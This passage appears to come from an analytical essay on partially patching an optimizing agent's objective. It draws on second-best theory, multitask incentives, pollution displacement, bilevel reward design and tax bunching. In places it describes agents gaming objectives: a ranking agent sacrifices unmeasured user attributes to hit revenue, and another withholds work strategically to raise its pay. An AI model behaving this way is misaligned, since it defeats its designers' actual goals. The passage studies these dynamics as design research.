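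The result depends little on how the agent measures change. If it minimized the total reduction in B, C and D instead, true utility would be 19.4 without the floor and still 16 with it. The revenue target matters more. The floor lowers true utility for any target between 1 and about 9.65, and raises it for higher targets, where the agent without the floor would have emptied the other attributes anyway. With a target of 7, the floor would still be worth having if the designer valued a unit of well-being more than about 2.6 units of any other attribute.

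Protecting only some of the omitted attributes can produce a worse outcome than protecting none. The danger is greatest with a moderate agent that, without the protection, would have spread its sacrifices sensibly across the omitted attributes.

### The theory of the second best

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster analyzed a general version of this problem in a 1956 economics article. At the best outcome, the rate at which people would willingly exchange any two goods equals the rate at which the constraints allow the exchange. They proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that the proof applies to constrained optimization in general, not only to markets, because it needs only some continuous variables, an objective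 and a constraint.

In the ranking system, protecting only some of the omitted attributes can lower true utility. Every attribute is at 5 in the best state, and B and C start there, so a designer might reasonably hold them at that level. But if the agent still requires revenue of 7, well-being falls to 1 and true utility is 18, compared with 19.2 without the protection. In the best state with revenue at 7, the other three attributes are at 4.12 each and true utility is 19.4.

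The example does not illustrate the full theorem. As Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, the theorem is about ratios, not levels. It also requires attributes that interact. Here each attribute adds a separate term to true utility and to the limit on attention, so B, C and D should all be lower but still equal.

Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, summarizes a case with interactions. A small country produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. It charges a fixed duty on Z, so people buy too much X and too little Z. With no other distortions, the ideal duty on Y would be zero. Given the duty on Z, the best duty on Y depends on how people use the goods:

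- If Y goes with X, the duty on Y should be higher than the duty on Z, because it discourages people from buying X.
- If Y is a substitute for both, its duty should be between zero and the duty on Z.
- If Y goes with Z, the country should subsidize Y, which brings back some purchases of Z.

A designer who did not know how the goods interact could not tell whether to tax Y or subsidize it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that a designer in this position should follow the ideal rule anyway. If the best setting is equally likely to be on either side of the setting that rule gives, and value falls faster the further one moves from the best setting, then departing from the rule in either direction loses more on average than it gains.

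Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that the same argument works from any starting point, so it supports leaving things as they are. He also doubts that value keeps falling faster, because a high enough tax on peanuts stops people buying them, and raising it further does no more harm. Where the curve is flattening, a small move in a random direction gains on average. Lipsey concludes that policymakers need to know about the particular market, and choosing patches seems to require similarly specific knowledge. He concedes that the theorem fails where two parts of a system don't affect each other, but knows of few demonstrated cases in real economies.

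### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, describe their results as variations on the second best. They study an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher teaches basic skills, which tests measure imperfectly, and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't measure at all.

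Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills and t₂ the effort on thinking skills. The teacher's personal cost of this effort is C(t₁, t₂). People enjoy some work, so the cost can fall at first as effort rises. C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of effort on each task, and C₁₂ and C₂₂ are the rates at which C₂ rises with t₁ and t₂, respectively. The school pays a bonus of α per unit of measured performance.

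1. The teacher increases t₁ until C₁ = α, where the next unit of effort costs as much as it earns.
2. Nothing rewards t₂, so the teacher increases it until C₂ = 0, where extra effort stops being enjoyable.
3. If a higher bonus raises t₁ by one small unit, C₂ rises by C₁₂. To bring C₂ back to zero, the teacher changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂.

When the tasks compete for energy, C₁₂ is positive and effort on thinking skills falls. If a unit of t₁ is worth B₁ to the school and a unit of t₂ is worth B₂, the effort that the bonus brings in has a net value per unit of

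B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, this is also the best bonus. Suppose both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces 0.6 units of thinking skills, the best bonus is 0.4. If it displaces 1.2, the best bonus is negative. Teachers who dislike risk should get a bonus closer to zero, because test scores are partly luck.

In the most extreme case, the best bonus is zero. Suppose a building contractor will happily work ten hours for a fixed wage, doesn't mind how the hours are divided, and follows the homeowner's instructions. The job needs both speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. If the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care, an even split is worth 25. Any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to spend all ten hours on speed, because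 hours spent on care earn no bonus, and the job is then worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the homeowner measures speed perfectly.

Evidence from two industries fits the model, though it doesn't directly measure effort moving between tasks. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the restaurant, so strong rewards for current sales are less likely to make them neglect it. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff was how hard the firm found it to measure each person's sales.

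The most useful idea for someone designing a patch is that the employer can encourage an unmeasured task by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it for effort. The revenue target of 5 discussed earlier works this way and gives a true utility of 19.8, compared with 19.2 for a target of 7. The designer has to accept less revenue, but doesn't have to measure well-being, diversity or engagement quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks cannot draw effort away from the rest.

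### When protection displaces nothing

Displacement occurs only if the agent needs something it can get by reducing the unprotected attributes. If the limit on attention were 148 instead of 100, an agent that needs revenue of 7 could reach (7, 5, 5, 7) without reducing anything, and a floor on well-being would have no effect. Spare resources do not prevent displacement when the agent maximizes revenue, because it would use the extra attention too.

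Complementary tasks can reverse the effect. If preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for basic skills increases effort on both. The best bonus is therefore larger than if the tasks were unrelated.

An unprotected attribute may also be tied to a protected one. Suppose users can't be well in a monotonous community, so that well-being (D) can never exceed 1.4 times diversity (C). A floor of 7 on well-being then keeps diversity at 5 or more. When the agent maximizes revenue, this single floor gives a true utility of 17.1, as much as separate floors on both. Engagement quality, which isn't tied to anything, still goes to zero.

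### Pollution moved from air to water

Environmental regulation provides some of the clearest measurements of displacement. *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act. If a monitor finds too much of a pollutant in the air, the government can declare the whole county in violation, and the state then has to reduce emissions there. Plants commonly comply by spraying water and chemicals through their exhaust, which leaves them with dirty water to dispose of. The rules on water are less complete. Gibson's data cover 689 chemicals, while the priority list under the Clean Water Act has 126.

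Gibson used plants' annual reports of their emissions from 1992 to 2014, focusing on particulates. In counties that violated the standard, air emissions fell only at plants within about a kilometre of a monitor whose readings exceeded it, so he counted only those plants as regulated. He compared each plant's emissions before and after regulation, allowing for changes common to all plants in each year.

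Regulated plants reduced their air emissions by 38% and increased their water emissions by 105%. Their releases to land did not change significantly. Air emissions had been roughly flat in the years before regulation, so the fall is less likely to reflect a temporary surge that triggered the regulation and then faded by itself.

These percentages are relative to different starting amounts, so the water may have gained less pollution than the air lost. If a plant released 100 tonnes into the air and 10 into the water, the same changes would remove 38 tonnes from the air and add 10.5 to the water. Total harm also depends on how dangerous each tonne is in air and in water, which Gibson did not estimate. Most plants calculate their reported emissions from engineering models instead of measuring them directly.

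Firms also moved pollution between plants. When regulators targeted an average plant, air emissions at the same firm's unregulated plants rose by 13%, offsetting 57% of the firm's reductions. A 13% rise can offset that much if the unregulated plants together emit about 1.7 times as much as the regulated ones did. In the published version, *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019), the rise is 11%. *Intrafirm Leakage* examines the ozone rules under the same Act and finds that increases at unregulated plants, together with plants moving out of regulated areas, fully offset the reductions at regulated plants.

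Earlier studies of the Clean Air Act found little or no movement of pollution between air and water. Greenstone (2003), in *Estimating regulation-induced substitution*, found no evidence of it in the iron and steel industry. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's 2009 study found none among chemical manufacturers. Hilary Sigman's 1996 study of chlorinated solvents also found none caused by the Act, but it found that plants changed where they released waste in response to the price of hazardous waste disposal.

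Gibson argues that studies of whole counties can miss the effect by averaging regulated plants with others that regulators left alone. If only one plant in ten is near an offending monitor, a doubling of its water emissions looks like an average rise of about 7%. He also notes that plants usually change once and then stay at the new level, so a study of yearly growth rates mixes a few years of change with many years of none. Both points convincingly explain why a study might miss displacement, but they don't show that it occurred in the steel or chemical plants, which may have had fewer ways to move their pollution. The evidence supports treating displacement as a serious possibility whose size varies between industries.

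### Measuring displacement in a particular system

The figures a designer usually watches may not show that anything is wrong. Under the floor on well-being, the agent that needs revenue of 7 still gets it, and well-being is exactly at the level the designer wanted. The floor's Lagrange multiplier in units of revenue is zero, because relaxing the floor would not bring the agent any revenue it wants.

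The designer has to measure the unprotected attributes too, and compare the patched system with an unpatched one that has the same revenue target. Comparing it with the starting state would overstate the floor's effect on those attributes. B and C together fall by 8 from the start, but they would have fallen by 2.8 without the floor, so displacement accounts for 5.2. In exchange, the floor preserves 2 units of well-being.

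Emission levels are more informative than ratios here. Gibson uses the ratio of water to air emissions to separate substitution from changes in output, since a plant that produces less may pollute both air and water less. But the ratio also rises if air emissions fall and water emissions stay the same, even though no extra pollution has reached the water.

With revenue at 7 and B equal to C, the limit on attention gives 2B² = 51 − D², so a small increase in D lowers B and C by a combined D/B times that increase. This ratio is 1.4 where the floor first binds, at D = 5.02, and 7 at D = 7. True utility counts all the attributes equally, so tightening the floor does more harm than good whenever the ratio is above 1. In a real system, the designer would need some way of comparing the attributes, as regulators need to compare a tonne of pollution in the air with a tonne in the river.

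The agent must also be unable to affect the comparison group. If a platform applies the floor to half its users but has one agent serve everybody, the agent can make up the lost revenue from the other half, much as firms increased emissions at their unregulated plants. Suppose diversity falls by 1 for the users with the floor and by 2 for the others. Comparing the groups would suggest that the floor had improved diversity by 1, when it had lowered diversity for everyone. The platform can avoid this by giving the comparison group a separate copy of the agent with its own revenue target.

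Measuring particular attributes cannot reveal a loss in an attribute that nobody has thought to measure. A broader measure, such as asking users to rate the whole feed, might reveal it. If the ratings tracked true utility, they would be lower with the floor than without it, even if nobody at the company had considered content diversity.

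## Whether a designer can plan for the agent's best response

A designer can compare patched and unpatched systems to detect displacement only after building both. The designer could instead predict how the agent will respond to each possible patch and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. This is a *bilevel problem*, because one optimization contains another. The designer picks rules r, which may include rewards, penalties and limits. The agent then picks its *best response* x*(r), the outcome that scores highest under those rules. The designer wants the rules that maximize U(x*(r)), where U is true utility. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the designer as leader and the agent as follower.

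A designer who plans ahead may choose a very different patch from one who reacts. In the earlier example of the ranking agent that needs revenue of 7, a designer who reacts to the observed fall in well-being sets a floor of 7, which lowers true utility from 19.2 to 16. A designer who plans ahead, and who can also set only one limit on well-being, would calculate that every binding floor does harm. The best limit is a ceiling of 4.12, which a designer reacting to a fall in well-being is unlikely to consider. With this ceiling, the agent takes less attention from engagement quality and diversity, so all three attributes end at 4.12 and true utility rises to 19.4.

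### The ceiling set by missing attributes

Planning cannot make up for an attribute that the rules leave out. Suppose the designer can reward only k of the four attributes but sets their weights perfectly. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum raises each rewarded attribute in proportion to its weight and lets the others fall to zero. Since true utility counts all attributes equally, equal weights are best. Each rewarded attribute then ends at 10/√k, for a true utility of 10√k. The table compares this with the earlier case, in which the agent maximizes revenue subject to floors at starting levels.

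| Attributes in the rules | Floors at starting levels | Best planned weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| A and D | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| A, C and D | 17.10 | 17.32 |
| All four | 18.00 | 20.00 |

If the designer has thought of only three attributes, even perfect weights leave true utility below its starting value of 18, so switching the agent off would be better. The designer gains 0.22 by planning the weights, and another 2.68 by discovering the fourth attribute and planning again.

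### Computing the response

A designer could try every rule and retrain the agent each time, but this is usually too slow. One alternative replaces the agent's problem with the conditions that hold at its optimum. If the agent maximizes A + wD, some multiplier λ ≥ 0 satisfies

1 = 2λA, w = 2λD and λ(100 − A² − D²) = 0.

The designer treats these equations as constraints and chooses w, A, D and λ together to maximize A + D, which gives w = 1. Wang explains that equations like the last one, which require a product to be zero, violate the constraint qualifications that much of classical optimization theory relies on.

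The conditions can also hold at outcomes the agent would never choose. In the earlier problem of minimizing cos x + c sin x, for example, the slope is zero at the maximum as well as the minimum, so a designer who checked only the slope could expect the agent to choose its worst option.

Another method has the designer choose the rules and a planned response together. When scoring a plan, the designer subtracts a penalty of λ times the gap between the agent's best possible score and its score under the planned response. This penalty does not affect the agent's own score. If λ is too small, the plan relies on a response the agent will not choose. For example, if the agent maximizes A and λ is 9, the best plan puts the agent at (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), worth 12.8. The agent would get only 0.15 units less revenue there than at its best response, but it still goes to (10, 0, 0, 0), worth 10.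 Even with λ at 99, the planned value is 10.3.

No finite weight on the gap removes this error, because the gap shrinks too fast near the optimum, as in Wang's earlier example. Penalizing the gap's square root does remove it, at any weight above about 7.8. In other problems penalizing the gap itself is enough, as with the chance constraint that Laguel and colleagues rewrote as two conditions. With 1,000 samples and a required probability of 99%, their proof holds only if the weight on the gap is more than ten times the weight on the other condition.

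The designer can also calculate how the best response changes as the rules change, and adjust the rules step by step. The resulting slope is called a *hypergradient*. In the example, w does not appear in A + D, so changing it affects true utility only through the agent's response. The slope is

10(1 − w)/(1 + w²)^(3/2).

At w = 0.5 this is about 3.6, so the designer should raise the weight, and at w = 1 it is zero.

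This works only if the response changes smoothly. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the response jumps at a safety weight of 1 and the slope is zero everywhere else. Researchers often smooth the response by giving the agent a small bonus for randomness, called an *entropy bonus*. With a bonus weight of 0.1, an agent facing a safety weight of 1.07 stays two thirds of the time. Without the bonus, no safety weight could single out this mix. The designer has to know the size of the bonus to find the weight that produces it.

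### When the agent is indifferent

If several responses are equally good for the agent, the designer has to assume which one it will choose. Under the *optimistic* convention, the designer assumes the agent picks the one that is best for the designer, and under the *pessimistic* convention, the one that is worst.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, adopt the optimistic convention and give an example with two followers. The leader earns 5 if one follower goes where the leader wants and 6 if both do, minus any payments. The first follower is indifferent at a payment of 1 and the second at a payment of 2. Under the optimistic convention, the first follower accepts a payment of 1, so the leader should pay exactly that and keep 4. Under the pessimistic convention, the first follower declines 1 but accepts anything higher. The leader then has no best payment,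 because any amount above 1 could be reduced slightly and still be accepted.

The example is also difficult for algorithms that improve by small steps. A small payment costs the leader money and changes nothing, so a search that starts at zero stays there. In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, the leader pays two simulated robots to finish at goals they like less. The leader's payoff was 0.07 when the algorithm started from the robots' actual best responses to the initial payments, and 8.94 when it started from the behaviour the leader wanted. A third starting point gave 1.75.

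Ties matter a lot when an objective stops rewarding further increases. If the ranking agent gets no credit for revenue above 5, all states with A ≥ 5 tie. The optimistic designer then expects (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20, while the pessimistic designer expects (5, 0, 0, 0), worth 5. The optimistic designer would expect 20 even from a constant objective.

The pessimistic convention extends the ceiling of 10√k to any objective and any limits that involve only k attributes, because the agent can let all the other attributes fall to zero without losing reward or breaking a limit. A designer can exceed the ceiling only by relying on something outside the objective and limits, such as the agent's tendency to avoid unnecessary changes.

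### Teaching a policy through rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this kind of planning as *policy teaching*. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a designer who adds incentives to an agent's existing rewards, within a budget. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) shows that a linear program finds suitable incentives if the designer knows the agent's rewards and has already chosen a policy for it to follow.

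Finding the best policy that a designer can induce within a budget is NP-hard. Zhang and Parkes prove this with an agent that passes a series of items and can take or leave each one. Taking an item has a cost for the agent and a value for the designer, and a payment equal to the cost is just enough to persuade the agent. Choosing which items to pay for within the budget is therefore the knapsack problem. Their exact solution method scales to about 20 states and five actions. The method can also require the chosen action to beat every alternative by a margin, so that the designer does not rely on the agent breaking ties in the designer's favour.

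In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022), the designer forbids certain actions instead of choosing a policy. The designer looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes every deterministic policy scoring within ε of the best avoid those actions, while keeping the agent's performance on the original task high.

If actions affect only the immediate reward, the answer is simple. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10, the permitted one earns 6, and the designer wants the permitted action to earn at least 1 more than the forbidden one. Someone reacting to the forbidden action might cut its reward to 5, a change of 5. Lowering it to 7.5 and raising the permitted action's reward to 8.5 achieves the same margin with a smaller change, about 3.5 in straight-line distance.

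Rare states need much larger margins, because an agent that is nearly optimal overall can still make a large mistake in them. The required margin is ε divided by the share of time the agent spends in the state. With ε = 0.1 and a state that accounts for 0.1% of the agent's time, the permitted action must earn at least 100 more than the forbidden one. This is a serious practical difficulty because catastrophic choices often arise in rare states.

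When actions also affect future states, even approximating the smallest change to the rewards well is NP-hard. Banihashem and colleagues therefore use a search that improves one policy at a time. In one simulated task, the designer wants to protect grass that the agent earns rewards for crossing. The search steered the agent to a different goal, because making it take the best permitted route to its original goal would have required larger changes.

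### When the agent's preferences are unknown

These methods need to know what the agent wants, which its ordinary behaviour reveals only partly. An agent that refuses to do a task without payment shows only that it dislikes the task. If it refuses a payment of 2 but accepts 3, its cost of doing the task is between 2 and 3. Zhang and Parkes automate this reasoning. Their algorithm guesses the agent's rewards, offers the payments that would be best if the guess were right, and uses the response to rule out wrong guesses. In their experiments, it needed very few rounds.

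In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang, Chen and Parkes extend the approach to other changes a designer might make, such as rearranging a website. They prove a limit on the number of rounds the designer needs. With 100 possible descriptions of the agent, outcomes worth between 0 and 20, and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 108 rounds. But they assume that the agent does not consider how its choices will affect later offers. An agent that did consider this might refuse to work until the offer reached 5, even if it was willing to work for 3.

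In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) identify another difficulty, which is that a designer who infers the wrong preference from an agent's behavior can mispredict its response to a change. Suppose one commuter values arriving at work and another values leaving home. They behave identically as long as everyone who leaves home arrives. If the designer closes a road so that some commuters never arrive, only the first has a reason to stay home.

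Their solution uses the designer's own changes to the rules. Each change puts the agent in a new situation, and its responses to several changes can together rule out explanations of its behavior that one response could not. They prove that this recovers the agent's reward, up to a constant, if the situations are varied enough and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The proof also assumes that the agent responds optimally, and the method needs a model or simulator of the environment.

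By their account, earlier methods such as SoBiRL (2025) and BC-HG (2026) need the agent's true reward function. SoBiRL must also be able to revisit the same situations repeatedly, and BC-HG also needs the agent's policy and value estimates.

One of their experiments shows why the response matters. A leader gets a reward of 1 whenever a follower goes from location 0 to location 1. The follower wants to continue to location 2, but the leader can force it back to 0, which reduces the follower's reward by 1. As long as the follower keeps going to location 1, the leader gets more reward by forcing it back. But the follower eventually learns to go straight from 0 to 2, and the leader then gets nothing. A version of the algorithm that ignored changes in the follower's response ended up with this result. The full version learned to let the follower continue, and did about as well as a version that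 knew the follower's true rewards.

Knowing the agent's rewards did not always give the best result. In a task about controlling a building's temperature, the version with the true rewards did worse than the one that estimated them, because the true rewards produced extremely steep slopes that left the search stuck at a poor solution.

### Whether planning is circular

Critics can object that planning for the agent's best response requires abilities the designer lacks. A designer who could write down the true utility could simply give it to the agent, and one who could predict the agent's behaviour would have few unpleasant surprises to patch.

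The first part of this objection does not apply to every designer. A government may know what it wants from a firm but cannot replace the firm's desire for profit. An employer may know how to judge a finished job but have no measure to write into a contract. In such cases the designer has to influence the agent through a limited set of rules, and planning helps the designer choose them.

People can also judge outcomes without writing down true utility. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) treats learning from human feedback as a bilevel problem. The designer looks for the reward model that best predicts people's preferences, and tests it on the behaviour of an agent trained on it. This checks the reward model on the behaviour it encourages, where its errors matter most. The method penalizes the planned response for how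 far it falls short of the agent's best response. It scored higher than the standard approach on two of three Atari games and about the same on the third, with steadier training. However, the preferences came from the games' actual scores, so the experiment had a perfect measure of true utility. Real people can compare only what they notice, and may miss the same attributes as the designer.

The need for a model of the agent is harder to avoid. Margins like those of Banihashem and colleagues protect against an agent that is slightly suboptimal, and Zhang and colleagues propose choosing changes that would have the same effect even if their estimate of the agent were slightly wrong. Neither protects against an agent of a different kind. The table shows what happens if the ranking agent maximizes revenue instead of stopping at 7.

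| Limit on well-being | Agent needs revenue of 7 | Agent maximizes revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 10.0 |
| Ceiling of 4.12 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Floor of 7 | 16.0 | 14.1 |

The planned ceiling has a higher expected value than the floor only if the designer is more than 55% confident that the agent will stop at 7. A designer who wanted the best worst-case result across both agents would choose a floor of 7.07, which is almost exactly the floor the reactive designer chose by copying the starting level.

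A designer can also use a contract that pays for results, which does not require observing the agent's actions. But paying for measured results can draw effort away from unmeasured tasks, and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, contract theory mostly assumes that the designer knows the agent's preferences. Their approach can learn those preferences, but only by observing the agent's decisions. A designer who does not know the preferences and cannot observe the decisions has no good basis for predicting the agent's response.

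### Testing planning against patching

The existing experiments compare planning with a fairly weak alternative. In 10 randomly generated games, Shen and colleagues' leader earned more than one that improved its own reward as though the follower's behaviour were fixed. Kusaka and colleagues used a similar comparison. But designers who patch a system can also undo their mistakes. If a floor on well-being lowered true utility, a designer with a good overall measure of utility could remove the floor, and would lose only the utility forgone while it was in place.

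A fairer test would give planners and patchers the same attributes, measurements and number of deployments. The planners would record the response they expected before each deployment, so that researchers could distinguish good predictions from luck. Researchers would score both groups by true utility over the whole period, including any harm from early failures. The test would also include some agents that differ from the planners' model. If planners won only when their model was right, the result would provide little evidence about new or rapidly improving agents. Planning should have its greatest advantage when the first failure is irreversible, because patchers then cannot learn from it.

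## Whether people and firms settle at the limit

Planning for an agent's best response usually means predicting its exact choice. For example, the ranking agent that faces a violation penalty keeps well-being at exactly 7 for any weight above 0.98. Economists can test this kind of prediction on real people and firms with thresholds in taxes and regulations. If a threshold attracts people or firms, an unusually large number of them should be right at it, a pattern called *bunching*.

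### A kink at 50,000

Suppose a government taxes income at 20% up to 50,000 and at 30% above that. Everyone pays 20% of their whole income plus an extra 10% of any amount over 50,000, so the kink at 50,000 is a violation penalty with a weight of 0.1. People's response depends on their *elasticity*, the percentage by which their income rises when the share they keep of each extra unit rises by 1%. In the standard model, a person earns n(1 − t)^e, where n is what they would earn without tax, t is the tax rate on extra income and e is the elasticity.

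Let the elasticity be 0.25. People who would have earned less than 50,000 under a flat 20% tax still earn the same amount. People with much higher incomes now keep 70% of each extra unit instead of 80%, so they earn about 3.3% less. People who would have earned between 50,000 and 50,000 × (0.8/0.7)^0.25, or about 51,700, now earn exactly 50,000. Cutting their earnings by 3.3% would take them below 50,000, where the rate is still 20% and they would want to earn more.

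For this group the penalty works as a prohibition on earning more than the threshold, but the rate needed to stop them there differs from person to person. An extra rate of about 6% stops someone who would have earned 51,000, but it takes about 25% to stop someone who would have earned 55,000. A kink therefore produces a spike in the number of people at the threshold but no gap above it.

### From a spike to an elasticity

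The bunching method estimates the elasticity from the size of the spike. If each 1,000-wide income band would have held 1,000 people without the kink, then 1,700 extra people at 50,000 must have come from incomes as high as 51,700, which implies an elasticity of 0.25.

Economists cannot observe the distribution without the kink, so they have to estimate it. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, do this as follows:

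1. Count the people in each narrow band of income around the threshold.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands nearest the threshold.
3. Add up how far the actual counts in those bands exceed the curve.
4. Raise the curve above the threshold until it contains the same total number of people as the data, because the people in the spike came from higher incomes.
5. Divide the excess by the curve's average height near the threshold.

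The result is the *excess mass*. Multiplying it by the width of a band gives the distance people moved. Dividing that distance by K × ln((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₂)) gives the elasticity, where K is the threshold and t₁ and t₂ are the rates below and above it. In the example, the elasticity is 1,697/6,677, or 0.254. There is a small error because the formula is an approximation for small kinks. The method counts several bands as part of the spike because few people can control their income precisely.

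### Notches and the range where nobody should be

Now suppose crossing 50,000 raises the rate to 30% on all income, which makes the threshold a notch. The tax jumps from 10,000 to 15,000. Someone who earns 55,000 takes home 38,500, but would take home 40,000 by earning 50,000. Take-home pay doesn't get back to 40,000 until income reaches 57,143. The *dominated range* lies between 50,000 and that point, where people could have more money for less work. Its width is the jump in tax divided by the share of extra income that people keep above the threshold, here 5,000/0.7.

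With an elasticity of 0.25, everyone who would have earned between 50,000 and about 70,000 without the notch would earn 50,000 instead. Even people with an elasticity of zero should leave the dominated range, although a kink would not move them.

Anyone still in the dominated range is making a mistake or cannot move, so the number of people there measures friction. If the range contains half as many people as the fitted curve predicts, about half of people are not responding. This test does not work for kinks, because any income above a kink could be somebody's best choice.

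People also lose much less by ignoring a kink than by ignoring a notch. In the example, a person who should move to the kink but doesn't loses the equivalent of at most 83, or about 0.2% of income, while someone just above the notch loses 5,000. A lack of bunching at a small kink may therefore mean only that adjusting isn't worth the effort. *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* uses the size of the losses people tolerate to calculate a range for their underlying elasticity.

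### Taxpayers in the United States and Denmark

Taxpayers bunch at far fewer kinks than the simple model predicts. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) examined American tax returns and found clear bunching, but only among the self-employed, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, where this subsidy for low earners stops growing. Saez also found some bunching at the income where people start to owe income tax, and none at any other kink.

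Chetty and colleagues had records for nearly the whole Danish population from 1994 to 2001. The share of extra income that people keep falls by about 30% at the threshold for the top tax rate and by about 11% at the middle threshold. The table gives the excess mass in bands of 1,000 kroner.

| Group | Threshold | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|
| All wage earners | Top | 0.81 |
| Married women | Top | 1.79 |
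| Single men | Top | 0.25 |
| Schoolteachers | Top | 3.54 |
| Military | Top | −0.12 (not significant) |
| All wage earners | Middle | 0.06 |
| Self-employed | Top | 18.4 |

The spike for wage earners is easy to see in a graph but implies a tiny response, with an elasticity of about 0.01. The threshold was 267,600 kroner in 2000, and the spike is about as large as one would expect if people earning up to 810 kroner more than that had moved down to the threshold. With an elasticity of 0.25, people earning up to 25,000 kroner above the threshold would have moved.

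The tax is very likely the cause, because the spike followed the threshold from year to year rather than rising with inflation or average wages. But wage earners responded less at the middle threshold than even an elasticity of 0.01 would predict, which is an excess mass of 0.16. Chetty and colleagues also followed people whose incomes were near one threshold and, two years later, near the other. These people bunched at the top threshold but not at the middle one. The researchers' explanation is that changing one's earnings often means finding another job, which is worth the trouble only when the tax change is large.

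People can also end up at a limit because someone else was optimizing. The teachers with more than 20,000 kroner of deductions did not start paying the top rate until their wages were well above the usual threshold, yet their wages still bunched at the usual threshold. Unions and employers had apparently set pay to suit the typical teacher.

How people respond also depends on how well they know the rules. Chetty, Friedman and Saez estimated that earnings responded to the Earned Income Tax Credit with an elasticity of 0.21 across the United States, but 0.58 in neighbourhoods where people knew more about it.

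### Friction at Pakistan's tax notches

Kleven and Waseem (2013) measured friction directly in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. Pakistan applied a single tax rate to a person's entire income, and the rate rose at each bracket, so every threshold was a notch. At 500,000 rupees, one more rupee of income raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees. Kleven and Waseem used all the personal tax returns filed for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million. The table gives results from the version in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, for taxpayers who did not report round thousands.

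| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Excess mass below a notch | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share in the dominated range who did not respond | 51% to 86% | About 90% |
| Elasticity after correcting for friction | Mostly 0.05 to 0.25 | Mostly about 0.05 or lower |

To correct for friction, Kleven and Waseem divide the excess mass by the share of people who respond. If 90% do not respond, bunching without friction would be ten times as large. The correction assumes that people further above the notch are as unresponsive as those in the dominated range. People further above have less to gain from moving, so they are probably less responsive, and the correction is likely too small.

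Many of the self-employed who stayed put were giving up about 2.5% of their income. Some had misunderstood the rules. Between 15% and 30% of people in dominated ranges reported a tax bill that did not match their stated income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below a notch. Almost everyone had left the dominated range after three years, although others entered it. Bunching also grew over the period, which suggests that taxpayers were learning.

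A spike at a limit can have causes other than optimization. Pakistan's notches are at round numbers, and many self-employed people report round incomes anyway. When Kleven and Waseem included these people, they subtracted the bunching found at similar round numbers that had no notch.

### Firms that stay small and cars that get heavier

French firms face many extra duties once they have 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan, and dismissing ten or more workers at once becomes more expensive. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used tax filings from 1995 to 2007, with a main sample of about 200,000 manufacturing firms. They found that the number of firms spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50.

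Their estimate of the rules' cost relies less on the spike than on the number of larger firms. The number of firms with n employees usually follows a power law. If it is proportional to 1/n², for instance, four times as many firms have 20 employees as have 40. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In France the line shifts down at 50 employees and continues with the same slope, as it would if the rules raised the cost of every worker in larger firms.

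Garicano and colleagues calculate that the rules have the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. Such a tax makes a firm above the threshold about 11% smaller at a given wage, under their baseline assumption about how output grows with employment. They put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP when wages cannot fall freely, as in France, and 1.3% when wages can. Unlike the spike, these totals depend heavily on their model of the economy.

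Japan's fuel-economy targets become easier to meet when a car's weight reaches certain thresholds. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that carmakers responded by making cars heavier. A carmaker has a reason to add weight up to the next threshold, but not beyond it. In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee reported that 10% of vehicles bunched at these thresholds. Because heavier cars do more harm to others, they estimated a loss of about $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, and about $700 million a year in total. The two loss figures imply that the rule changed the weight of roughly 470,000 cars a year.

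### Changing the record

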